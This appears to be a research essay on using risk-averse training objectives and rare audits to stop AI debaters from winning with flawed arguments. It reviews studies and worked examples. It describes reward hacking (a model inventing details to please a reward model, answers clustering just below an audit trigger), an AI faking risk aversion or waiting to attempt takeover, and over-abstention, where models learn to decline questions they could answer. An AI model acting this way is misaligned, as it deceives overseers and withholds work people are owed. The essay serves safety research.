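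Bad outcomes are frequent in these tasks. In the maze task, every visit to the risky square adds random noise with a standard deviation of 30 points, so about half of the visits lose points. Rare audits are much harder for a method that predicts quantiles. If the network predicts 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at about 1.6%. An event with a probability of 0.1% doesn't change any of them, whatever the penalty, so the network would predict a value of 1 for a flawed argument and 0.8 for a sound one. The quantile term would then favour flawed arguments, and only the CVaR term would respond to audits. Representing a 0.1% event takes more than 500 quantiles, and learning the lowest ones accurately requires catching many flawed arguments.

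### Remedies that target the rare event

Greenberg and colleagues' second remedy is to make bad conditions more common in training. The sampler controls features of the environment, such as how often the guard appears and how much it charges. After each batch, it shifts toward the conditions that produced the worst results. To keep the estimate correct, each episode's weight is the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler. They proved that sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which makes up for the discarded data.

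In the maze, oversampling without the gradual schedule failed to find the long path, as did the standard method, but the two remedies together found it. The combination was also tested on a rarer danger, in a driving task at α = 1%. The car ahead brakes hard with a probability of 0.2% at each of 20 decisions, so only about 4% of episodes contain an emergency. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the other methods. Its car kept a safer distance and avoided the accidents that the risk-neutral car occasionally had.

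Emergency braking is easy to oversample in a simulator. For a debater, the rare condition is the audit, so oversampling it requires more audits. A developer could raise the audit rate from 0.1% to 5% and divide the weight of each catch by 50. The average update would stay the same and the noise from catches would fall by a factor of about seven, but the auditors would do 50 times as much work. With that many audits, a risk-neutral debater would need a penalty of only 3.

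Choosing which debates to audit is more promising. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a fixed number of queries when different parts of a process can be queried separately. Their method uses a pilot model to estimate how much the uncertainty about each part affects CVaR, then directs further queries to the parts with the largest effect. With enough queries, and under some conditions, it is about as accurate as an allocation made with full knowledge of the process. An auditor might use the same idea to concentrate on the kinds of question where the tail is least certain. However, the method measures the CVaR of a fixed policy, and a debater in training keeps changing. Bourigault and colleagues also identify conditions under which the best allocation for the tail is also the best for the average, in which case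 a risk-neutral developer would direct audits to the same kinds of question.

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the tail of a distribution from only a few bad outcomes. Its central result is that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has only two parameters. Hydrologists use this to estimate the size of floods larger than any on record. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fitted such a curve to the worst 4% of the returns that its agent predicted for each action. Ordinary estimates of extreme quantiles are noisy because few observations lie near them, and the fitted curve reduces this noise.

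The method was tested on three simulated robots, with a penalty for going too fast or leaning too far. Its agents were in the risky range about 3% to 4% of the time, compared with 11% to 56% for three other risk-averse methods. On one robot, the agent's caution meant it earned less than a third of the reward of the best competing method.

NS and colleagues call these penalties very rare, but each occurred on 5% of risky steps, and training lasted 100,000 steps. An agent that spent a fifth of those steps in the risky range would have received about 1,000 penalties, compared with about 20 at a rate of 0.1%.

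Audits pose a deeper problem for extrapolation, which works when moderately bad outcomes are informative about terrible ones, as ordinary floods are about great ones. Ordinary defeats carry no information about how often auditors check debates or what they find. If every catch carries the same penalty F, the outcomes also jump from a defeat to −F, and the theorem does not cover a distribution with such a jump at its end. The theory could help somewhat if auditors graded flaws by severity, because a developer could then estimate the largest penalties from the smaller ones, but estimating the rate of catches would still require some catches.

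*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the fitted tail in training. For each update, the method generates a complete sample of losses, chooses a threshold, estimates CVaR from the fitted curve and differentiates that estimate with respect to the policy's parameters. This requires losses that change smoothly with the parameters. A debater's loss depends on the words it samples and on a verdict, so the method cannot be applied directly.

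### Reusing audited transcripts

If catches are scarce, a developer could use each one more than once. Luo and colleagues used a store of past episodes for their risk-neutral policy. A developer could similarly keep every audited transcript and include some of them in later updates, which requires no new audits.

The simplest benefit of spreading a caught argument over several updates is smoother training. If the argument enters ten successive updates at a tenth of its weight, its total effect is about the same, but the largest single change it causes is a tenth of the size. The number of independent catches does not change, so √(np) still limits how well the debater can learn the average effect of audits.

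Old transcripts also go out of date as the debater changes. To correct for this, training would multiply each stored argument's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the debater wrote it. This ratio soon becomes useless for long texts. If the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) falls by just 1%, the probability of a 2,000-token argument falls by a factor of more than 500 million. The transcript then has practically no weight, even though the debater may still be making the same kind of flawed argument in slightly different words.

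A developer could instead train a second model on the audited transcripts to predict which arguments an audit would catch, and penalise debates based on its predictions. One catch could then affect the rewards of thousands of unaudited debates, which reweighting rewards cannot achieve. But the debater would learn to exploit the second model's mistakes, as it does the judge's, so some fresh audits would still be needed to find the flaws that the second model misses. None of this requires risk aversion. A risk-neutral debater with a penalty of 199 could be trained using the same stored transcripts and second model, while still learning from all 512 debates in each batch.

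## What sound but risky arguments lose

Most of the examples so far have given a sound argument a certain reward of 0.8. In a real debate, the judge may reject a sound argument, or an auditor may report a flaw that isn't there. A risk-averse debater may therefore avoid making some sound arguments, and this loss corresponds to the burden of bearing risk that Kaplow described. The premise that risk-averse training does little harm holds only if it loses few more sound arguments than a larger penalty with the same deterrent effect would.

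### Mistaken audits

Suppose auditors find 90% of the flaws in the arguments they check, but also report a flaw in 10% of the sound arguments they check. If they audit 1% of arguments, a flawed argument has a 0.9% chance of scoring −F, and a sound one has a 0.1% chance. Otherwise, the flawed argument scores 1 and the sound one scores 0.8, as before.

With these mistakes, deterrence requires a larger penalty. A risk-neutral debater needs about 24 instead of 19, and a debater trained on CVaR at α = 5% needs about 0.23 instead of 0. At those penalties, mistaken audits lower the value of a sound argument by 0.025 for the risk-neutral debater and 0.021 under CVaR, with exponential utility at β = 1 in between at 0.022. Without risk aversion, a penalty of 0.23 would lower that value by only 0.001. Compared with that loss, CVaR multiplies the loss by about 20, and the larger penalty multiplies it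 by about 24. The two approaches harm sound arguments by similar amounts because a sound argument that an auditor wrongly condemns gets the same −F as a flawed one that an auditor catches, and training uses only the reward.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues show that deterrence is proportional to the share of flawed answers that auditors condemn minus the share of sound answers they condemn. That difference is 80 percentage points here. Deterrence weakens further if the model cannot reliably produce a sound answer when it aims for one. If the model produces the opposite of what it aimed for 10% of the time, the difference falls to 64 points.

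Adding a second auditor would protect sound arguments better than changing the objective. If the second auditor must confirm every reported flaw, and the two make mistakes independently, together they condemn 81% of flawed arguments and 1% of sound ones. The gap between these rates is still 80 percentage points, so the penalty stays at about 24, but sound arguments lose a tenth as much. This adds little work because the second auditor sees only arguments that the first has condemned.

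### Ordinary defeats

Unlike a larger penalty for caught flaws, a risk-averse objective makes a sound argument less attractive to the debater if it might lose. Suppose a sound argument on a difficult question wins 70% of the time, earning 1, and otherwise earns 0. The debater could instead give a hedged answer that commits to very little and always earns 0.3. The table compares four objectives, each with the smallest penalty that deters the flawed argument in the running example, where audits make no mistakes.

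| Objective | Penalty (F) | Value of the difficult argument | Win rate needed to beat the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 19 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Exponential utility, β = 1 | 2.14 | 0.58 | 41% |
| Exponential utility, β = 4 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 71% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 0 | 0 | 96.5% |

At the usual settings of β = 1 and α = 5%, only CVaR picks the hedge. Defeats make up 30% of the argument's outcomes, so the worst 5% are all defeats, and CVaR ignores the 70% that are not. A developer would have to raise α above about 43% to make CVaR prefer the argument, and at that level CVaR multiplies the weight of an audit by only 2.3 instead of 20.

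Exponential utility is gentler than CVaR because it includes every outcome and weights each by the size of the loss. At β = 1, a defeat has 2.7 times the weight of a win, while a caught argument with a penalty of 2.14 has 23 times the weight, so training mainly discourages arguments that get caught. CVaR selects outcomes by rank alone, so its tail can include narrow defeats as easily as catastrophes.

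A larger β removes this advantage. The hedge scores higher once β exceeds about 3.85, and at β = 4 the objective weights a defeat 55 times as heavily as a win. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, note that the objective approaches the minimum reward at the risk-averse extreme, which here is 0, as under CVaR. The threshold also depends on the reward scale. If the reward for a win is 4 instead of 1 and the reward for the hedge is 1.2 instead of 0.3, a β of 1 is already large enough to favor the hedge.

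How much this matters depends on how often sound arguments lose. They may lose often in debate, since Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to stop their critic from winning almost every time. They also tried an "Honest Broker" prompt, which instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws. But the critic's reward was still the share of votes the solver lost, so training gave it a reason to ignore that instruction.

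### When the flawed argument is the safe one

The hedge contains no error, but a more serious problem arises when the debater can also write a flawed argument that always persuades the judge. If α is 5%, the audit rate is 1% and the penalty is 1, the flawed argument is worth 0.6 under CVaR, the hedge 0.3 and the difficult sound argument 0. With the matching risk-neutral penalty of 39, the flawed argument and the hedge keep the same values, but the sound argument is worth 0.7 and ranks first.

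Under CVaR, a penalty above 2.5 makes the debater prefer the hedge to the flawed argument, but the sound argument still ranks last, however large the penalty. With exponential utility, the debater prefers the sound argument to the flawed one once the penalty reaches about 3. This is equivalent to a risk-neutral penalty of 29, exactly the penalty a risk-neutral debater needs to have the same preference.

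One would expect a strongly risk-averse debater to hedge, concede whenever conceding earns any reward, avoid true claims that are hard to defend, and prefer a flawed argument that wins reliably to a sound one that could be contested. These predictions follow from the objective, but training may not match them exactly. For instance, a CVaR debater that already writes the difficult argument may never learn to hedge, because CVaR trains only on the worst outcomes, and these give no gradient if they are all identical defeats (blindness to success).

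One experiment seems to contradict the prediction about hard claims, but its models had no safe answer to choose, because the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) grouped maths questions into bundles, scored each bundle by its number of correct answers, gave extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignored the best ones. Their models did better than models trained on average reward, which the authors attribute to a stronger training signal from hard problems.

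The effect of risk aversion also depends on whether it is applied across a pool of questions or within each one. Across a pool, it gives more weight to hard questions because they fill the tail, whereas within each question it shifts training toward easier ones. Jiang and colleagues found that a *risk-seeking* exponential objective shifts training toward questions that the model usually gets wrong. They did not test the risk-averse side, but the same formula with β = 1 gives the most total weight to questions with a success rate of about 62%, up from 50%. A debater trained this way would concentrate on avoiding rare defeats on fairly easy questions.

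### Overcaution and abstention in trained models

Researchers have seen overcaution from CVaR in simulated control tasks. In Greenberg and colleagues' driving task, the standard tail-only learner kept an unnecessarily large distance from the car ahead, and in their server-rental task it rented more servers than their method needed. In *ACReL* (2021), agents crossing a grid with lava generally kept further from the lava as α fell. Some kept slightly further away than the best policy would, but this also happened at α = 100%, so risk aversion cannot be the whole explanation.

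The evidence from language models is milder. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their risk-averse models beat ordinary fine-tuning over all prompts, not just the worst ones. Liu and colleagues trained models at α = 10% and scored them on the worst 80% of outputs, which is close to the average. At writing positive film reviews, such a model scored 0.79, against 0.91 for one trained at 80%, although results varied a lot between runs. The scores for avoiding harmful answers were nearly equal. These rewards measure sentiment and harmlessness, so a bland answer can score well, and the results are weak evidence about whether a debater would stop making difficult arguments.

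Abstention is better documented, but in models trained to maximize average reward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10. On logic puzzles with λ = 10, a small model declined 97% of the easy problems around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it ended up declining everything.

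On harder competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose to 34%. The share of problems the model solved fell from about 89% to 63%, so it gave up roughly three correct answers for every error it avoided. That is worthwhile when an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not when losing a debate does no harm.

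CVaR would impose a similar trade on ordinary defeats. If an argument loses less than 5% of the time, its CVaR at α = 5% equals its average reward with every defeat scored as −19. That penalty is close to the λ of 20 at which the puzzle model stopped answering. A larger penalty for caught flaws does not impose this trade on ordinary defeats, although it can still make a debater hesitate when the debater cannot tell whether its argument is sound.

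A model can also learn to abstain on questions it answers well. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. Wrong answers were penalized, and answering every question would have lost points on average. Within ten steps, the model's median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When made to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so it had learned a general habit of declining from the hard questions.

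Once a model has learned not to answer, training is slow to reverse this. If the model answers with probability σ, the gradient that changes σ is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is almost zero once the model has nearly stopped answering. Training usually includes a term that keeps the model near its original behaviour, but the gradient from that term shrinks by the same factor. A larger model in the same study stayed silent for about 6,000 steps before it recovered.

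This collapse can happen only if answering every question scores worse than declining. CVaR could make that true even when average reward would not, because in the example any argument that loses more than 3.5% of the time scores lower than the hedge under CVaR.

### A solver and an auditor that both learn

Agarwal and colleagues studied what happens when the auditor is also a model in training. In their game, a solver gives either a sound or a flawed answer, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver gains Ω from a flawed answer and loses L if the auditor checks it. The auditor gains v for catching a flawed answer, loses w for checking a sound one, and also loses k for every check.

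If the solver is always sound, the auditor has no reason to check, and if the auditor never checks, the solver has no reason to be sound. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which either player always does the same thing. It has a mixed one, in which each player is indifferent between its options:

share of sound answers = (v − k)/(v + w)

audit rate = Ω/L

With Ω = 0.2 and L = 20, the audit rate is 1%. Doubling L to 40 halves the audit rate to 0.5%, but the share of sound answers stays the same because L does not appear in its formula. A larger penalty makes the solver more careful at first, so the auditor finds fewer flaws and checks less, until the solver benefits from flawed answers again. Changing the auditor's rewards does increase the share of sound answers. With w = 1 and k = 0.1, raising v from 1 to 3 increases it from 45% to 72.5%.

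Earlier work on inspection games called this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which stronger punishment reduced inspection but also affected offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. Models that are learning may not settle at the equilibrium either, because it is generally unstable.

Risk aversion would create the same problem as a larger penalty, because both reduce the number of audits needed to deter the solver. The developer can avoid this by fixing the audit rate, at 1% as in the other examples here, so that the auditor cannot respond to good behaviour by checking less. Agarwal and colleagues propose a compromise in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the others, so an auditor that stops flagging cannot hide errors.

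In the experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B played the game on programming problems. The solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug in the program, or declined. An outer algorithm switched among eight sets of rewards as the two models changed. Each method had one training run.

With adaptive rewards, the share of samples in which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed near 60% in the runs with fixed rewards and in a run that trained the solver alone. One fixed-reward run showed the predicted loss of oversight. At a checkpoint partway through training, its auditor flagged nothing 99.7% of the time.

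Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On 400 newer problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the adaptive solver gave wrong programs on 57%, against 84% for the run with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems overall. It was selective about which problems it declined. When the team forced it to answer them, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% across all the problems.

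The near-universal abstention mentioned earlier came from a separate run that trained only the solver. In that run, a correct program earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and declining earned 0.1. The final model declined 97.5% of the validation problems and all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. The main solver-only run, in which declining earned 0, did not collapse into abstention.

The final model earned about 0.11 per problem, while answering everything would probably have earned more than 0.3, so average reward does not favour this behaviour. A likely cause is that the training method divides advantages by their standard deviation within each group. If seven of eight attempts fail and one declines, the 0.1 for declining becomes an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a lone correct program would get. In a related result, Che and colleagues proved that when at most one sample in a group answers, this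 division makes every penalty for a wrong answer act like a penalty of 1. So a developer who sees a debater retreat from risky arguments should check for this division before blaming risk aversion.

### Ways to protect sound arguments

One reply is to subtract a baseline for each question's difficulty, so that debaters are not penalized for drawing hard questions. Like pooling regret, this helps when questions share one tail, but it does not change the choice between the difficult argument and the hedge. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward on that question lowers the difficult argument's CVaR from 0 to −0.5 and the hedge's from 0.3 to −0.2, so the hedge still ranks higher. The subtraction also leaves the ranking unchanged under exponential utility.

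A more direct remedy is to apply risk aversion only to audits. Let J be the judge's reward, and let A be the change an audit makes to it: −(F + J) if it finds a flaw, and 0 otherwise. The developer then maximises

E[J] + CVaR_α(A).

The difficult argument is worth 0.7 again, because its defeats count only toward the ordinary average. But as long as audits catch flaws in less than a fraction α of debates, the second term is the average of A divided by α, so each catch is weighted by 1/α, as it would be under the larger risk-neutral penalty that matches CVaR.

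This is a penalty schedule without even the moving cap that distinguished CVaR from a fixed penalty, because A's threshold stays at 0 whatever mixture of arguments the debater writes. Applying exponential utility to A also gives a penalty schedule. The remedy keeps the low-cost premise by giving up the claim that a larger penalty could not do the same.

A developer could also reward arguments that pass an audit. With a penalty F for failing and a bonus B for passing, one accurate audit cancels an advantage of 1 + F + B for a risk-neutral debater, so a penalty of 5 and a bonus of 14 deter as much as a penalty of 19 alone. Hedges must not qualify for the bonus, or the debater will earn it by saying nothing that could be wrong. The random-review scheme of Agarwal and colleagues treats a confirmed pass as a separate outcome, so a developer could reward it without treating unchecked answers as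 correct.

The bonus hardly works on a risk-averse debater, though. At an audit rate of 1%, the bonus is among a sound argument's best outcomes, which CVaR ignores, and exponential utility with β = 1 shrinks a bonus of 14 to less than half a point. This is a reason to keep average reward as the training objective.

Che and colleagues suggest removing the option to abstain during training. Their model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. They reward correct answers and score the confidence report separately, so the model gains by reporting its true chance of being right. In three runs with the small model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. A debater could likewise always argue its best case and state how confident it is. With a risk-averse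 objective, however, removing the option to hedge would leave the reliable but flawed argument as the safest one to write.

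## What experiments with language models show

None of the experiments discussed here trains a debater on a risk-averse objective while auditors check a small share of its debates. Several come close, and each of those includes some of these elements.

| Experiment | Debate | Audits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | None | Average reward |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No | By a second model in training | Average reward |
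| Wang and colleagues | No | Random, 2% to 20% | Average reward |
| Dong and colleagues | No | None | Exponential utility |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | No | None, every output scored | CVaR |
| Liu and colleagues | No | None, every output scored | CVaR |

Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how debaters exploit a judge that nobody audits. Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how a learner responds to rare fines. The two CVaR studies show the effect of giving bad outcomes extra weight once a developer can see them.

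### Rare large fines against frequent small ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction that risk-neutral learners respond only to the expected fine. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model stands in for the debate judge. Without audits, the trained model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% of test questions, up from 83% before training, because the reward model gave higher scores to confident specifics than to admissions of ignorance. The reward model also missed the error when an answer agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, but it did not score such answers higher, and they became no more common.

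An audit replaced the reward model's score z with a measure of true quality t, taken from two larger reward models, and subtracted a fine. The audited answer received

t − F · max(0, z − t − τ).

The fine F applies only when the reward model overrated the answer by more than a tolerance τ. Before training, nine in ten answers were within this tolerance. The team compared three settings, with audit rates (p) of 2%, 5% and 20% and respective fines of 50, 20 and 5, so that pF was always 1. Each setting had three runs of 600 steps, with 512 answers per step. Two judge models from an unrelated family then compared the final answers with those the model wrote before this training. The last column below shows the gain in win rate relative to training without audits, divided by the number of audits.

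| Audit rate (p) | Fine (F) | Win rate | Audits per run | Gain per thousand audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.666 | 0 | none |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 6,100 | 0.0010 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 15,400 | 0.0028 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 61,400 | 0.0008 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 15,400 | 0.0009 |

The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. If only the expected fine mattered, the win rate would have stayed level. Auditing at 5% gave the largest gain per audit, although results varied widely between those runs. The gain at 2% was within the usual variation between runs.

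Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise in training. The extreme advantages that disrupt training reached −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, but only −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

Forfeiture may explain some of the rest. An audit takes away the unearned part of the score as well as imposing the fine, so a higher audit rate lowers the model's expected score more even when pF stays the same. The runs at 5% without a fine isolate this effect and gained 0.014, about a third of the gain with the fine. Wang and colleagues conclude that fines account for most of the gain, which seems right at 5%. At 20%, though, the model forfeits its unearned score four times as often, and four times 0.014 would exceed the whole gain observed there. Separating the effects of forfeiture and fines would require a run at 20% without fines. Forfeiture cannot explain much of the jump between 2%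 and 5%, where noise is the more likely cause.

The rare audits reduced exploitation. Without audits, 41% of the improvement in the reward model's score had no counterpart in true quality. With audits at 2%, this share fell to 20%, about the same as at 5%. But the measure of true quality rose only slightly, from 1.67 to 1.72. The model lost much of its unearned reward but did not learn to write much better answers, like the maze agent that learned to avoid the guard but never reached the target. Since audits put the measure of true quality into the reward, the outside judges' verdict is a more reliable measure of how good the answers were.

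The team also tried auditing answers that two reward models scored very differently. This achieved the highest win rate of any partial audit, 0.731, but it checked 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. The win rate gain per thousand audits was 0.0026, no more than with random audits at 5%. There was also a slight sign of evasion, as 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggers an audit. The uncertainty range for the difference from random audits included zero.

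### Why a tail objective would keep the noise

A developer could repeat this experiment with an audit rate of 2%, a fine of 5 and CVaR at α = 10%. In the simple case with two outcomes, CVaR makes the 2% rate have the same effect as a 20% rate, so the developer might hope for the win rate of 0.714 with a tenth as many audits.

But each batch would still contain about 10 audited answers instead of about 100, and each fined answer would count ten times as much. This is nearly the same as the run with a 2% audit rate and a fine of 50, which achieved only 0.672. The number of audits behind each update is what improved between the rows of the table, and a tail objective doesn't change it. Exponential utility doesn't change it either, and its spikes are as large as those of the explicit penalty it replaces.

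CVaR could still do better than the matching fine because it caps the reward for exploiting the judge, but it is hard to say how much the cap would help here. Eight answers per question are too few to give each question its own tail at α = 10%, and a tail pooled across the batch would hold about 51 of the 512 answers. Early in training, only about one audited answer per batch would exceed the tolerance. The other 50 or so answers in the tail would mostly be ones that the reward model scored low for ordinary reasons.

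Wang and colleagues did not train the kind of learner these predictions describe. Their policies and exploitable reward models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the policies did not debate an opponent. They tested audits on only one pairing of policy and reward model, with one expected fine. Even their lowest audit rate, 2%, is 20 times the 0.1% used in some of the examples above. But each run took less than nine hours on four graphics processors, so adding the CVaR condition would take little compute.

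### CVaR when every bad outcome is visible

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on CVaR for a different purpose, to prevent rare toxic or hostile text. The models continued the openings of film reviews and online comments, and an automatic classifier scored each continuation for positive sentiment or lack of toxicity. The researchers started with models already trained on positive examples and introduced risk aversion gradually. The resulting models improved most over ordinary fine-tuning on the most negative and toxic openings.

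In one example, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", which scores +0.69, while the ordinary model's continuation scores −1.50. The classifier rewards the change of tone even though it makes little sense in context. A debater trained above all to avoid bad verdicts could similarly learn to say things that improve its verdict but don't fit the rest of its argument.

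Liu and colleagues used the same method as a baseline on Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. They scored each trained model on the worst 20% and the worst 80% of its outputs. The worst-80% score is close to an average. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Trained at α = 10%: worst 20% | Trained at α = 10%: worst 80% | Trained at α = 90%: worst 20% | Trained at α = 90%: worst 80% |
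|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 9.14 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.086 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Risk aversion improved the worst outputs on all three tasks. It lowered the near-average score only for film reviews, where the results varied a lot between runs. On the other two tasks, where a bland answer can score well, the near-average score was slightly higher.

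Their own method trains one model that takes the risk level α as an input, so a user can choose it after training. The model was trained on five risk levels. At four levels in between, it worked nearly as well as models trained specifically for them. When they trained separate models for single risk levels, learning a threshold for each question usually worked better than keeping only the lowest-scoring outputs.

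In both studies, the classifier scores every output. At α = 10%, a batch of 512 outputs has about 51 in its tail, and the developer knows how bad each of them is. With audits, by contrast, if half of 512 arguments are flawed and auditors check 1% of the 512, the developer learns of two or three flaws, and the other 250 or so look like successes. The CVaR studies are therefore evidence that a language model can learn from its worst outcomes without losing much performance on easy tasks, but they don't test the discovery premise.

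### Risk-averse objectives and risk-averse models

A risk-averse training objective need not give a model any attitude to risk, because the objective is only a rule for turning rewards into updates. A debater trained with CVaR may write sound arguments simply because the updates made flawed ones less likely, and it may have no information about audits. Its training would give no reason to expect it to choose $40 over a coin flip for $100, or the reverse.

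A risk-averse *disposition* is a trained model's tendency to prefer safer options, including in situations not seen in training. Ordinary average-reward training can produce this disposition, for instance by rewarding the model whenever it picks the sure $40.

The difference matters when audits are rare, because a model with the right disposition might avoid a penalty it has read about but never received.

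### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends making AIs risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. It addresses a broader concern than dishonest debate, namely that an AI might have goals its developers never intended and try to seize control to pursue them. The developers could offer to pay the AI for cooperating, but if it values resources in proportion to their amount and estimates that a takeover has a 50% chance of success, they would have to offer more than half of the universe's resources.

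An AI with exponential utility would settle for much less. With β at 0.01 per dollar, its utility from a wealth of w dollars is, up to scale, 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1 however large w becomes. Suppose it believes there is a 51% chance that the developers will honour an offer of x dollars, and that it ends up with nothing if they don't or if a takeover fails. It then cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

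so an offer of about $394 is enough. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future money at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day.

Making the AI still more risk averse would eventually backfire, because if β is too high, the AI prefers stealing $10 with near certainty to a larger payment that might not arrive. The equivalent in debate would be replacing a strong argument with a hedge.

The idea goes back at least to 2011. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, considered an AI that is unsure whether it would win a conflict with humans, and argued that risk aversion would lead it to accept a credible offer of cooperation. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, presented the same proposal as joint work, mostly by Shulman. Shulman expected most goals to make an AI risk averse about resources anyway, and expected design to extend the effect.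 Forethought is less confident that most goals would do this. Its standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn each extra dollar into more of them, which makes it risk neutral about money unless training changes that.

Forethought also discusses work that people cannot easily evaluate, and lists audits and debate among the ways to keep such work honest. An AI that places an enormous value on takeover will submit bad work and risk being caught by an audit. The same audit is a much stronger deterrent to an AI that values takeover little more than a salary.

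One of the proposed training methods uses the equivalence between exponential utility and a reward schedule in the opposite direction. It leaves the reward alone and shows the model a payment that grows faster than the reward. Suppose a reward of r earns a payment of

−100 · log(1 − 0.9r)

dollars. A reward of 0.5 then pays $60 and a reward of 1 pays $230. Average-reward training is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1. It is therefore also indifferent between a sure $60 and an even chance of $230 or nothing, just as an AI with exponential utility at β = 0.01 would be. If the model comes to care about the payments, training pushes it to care about them in a risk-averse way.

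The method has no effect when only two rewards are possible, because any AI that wants more money will try to make the larger payment more likely. A debate that ends in a win or a loss has only two possible rewards until an audit adds a third. By the same formula, a penalty of 19 would become a fine of about $290, but the debater would still have to learn about that fine by being caught.

### Objections to the proposal

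Risk aversion offers no protection against an AI that is almost sure it will succeed. Forethought accepts this and hopes to reach agreements with earlier, weaker AIs that could help to align the later ones. A debater would likewise see no risk in making a flawed argument if it had obfuscated the flaw so well that it expected no auditor to find it. Risk aversion might also make an AI wait for a safer opportunity, when a bolder AI would have tried early, failed and given people a warning.

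An AI that already has other goals could also pretend to be risk averse during training. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple enough for training to instil before the AI can deceive anyone. It cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk averse. The experiment shows that the behaviour can appear quickly, but provides little evidence about whether it would last in an AI with reasons to drop it.

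Training a language model to be cautious might also make it timid or unambitious, because these traits may tend to go together in the characters in its training text. Forethought recommends testing for this. It also warns that an AI with exponential utility might refuse instructions that slightly raise a near-zero risk of catastrophe, so it advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising welfare without constraints.

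Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks irrational, and a capable AI might reason its way out of that preference. Whether it does depends partly on the form of its risk aversion. Exponential utility satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, including independence. An agent with exponential utility that turns down each of many independent gambles also turns down the whole set, so expecting to face the same gamble a thousand times gives it no reason to take more risk.

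CVaR lacks this property. In the running example with a penalty of 5 and an audit rate of 1%, a flawed argument has a CVaR of −0.2 at α = 5%, compared with 0.8 for a sound argument. But suppose a debater applies CVaR to its average reward over a thousand independent debates. Even in the worst 5% of cases, it expects to be caught only about 17 times, so writing flawed arguments throughout has a CVaR of about 0.90, which is higher than the 0.8 for sound arguments. A debater that applied CVaR to its whole career would therefore write flawed arguments. Training on one debate at a time avoids the problem because the objective never adds the debates together, but a model that applies CVaR in its own planning might still do so.

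### From small gambles to very large ones

Developers can train a model on gambles worth a few hundred dollars, but not on a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far risk aversion generalizes by training Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and then asking it about gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

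Before training, the model chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", about 2% of the time at the highest stakes. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to about 70%, and a variant that included questions with equally good options had about the same effect. The rate was 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. Similar effects appeared in four other models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

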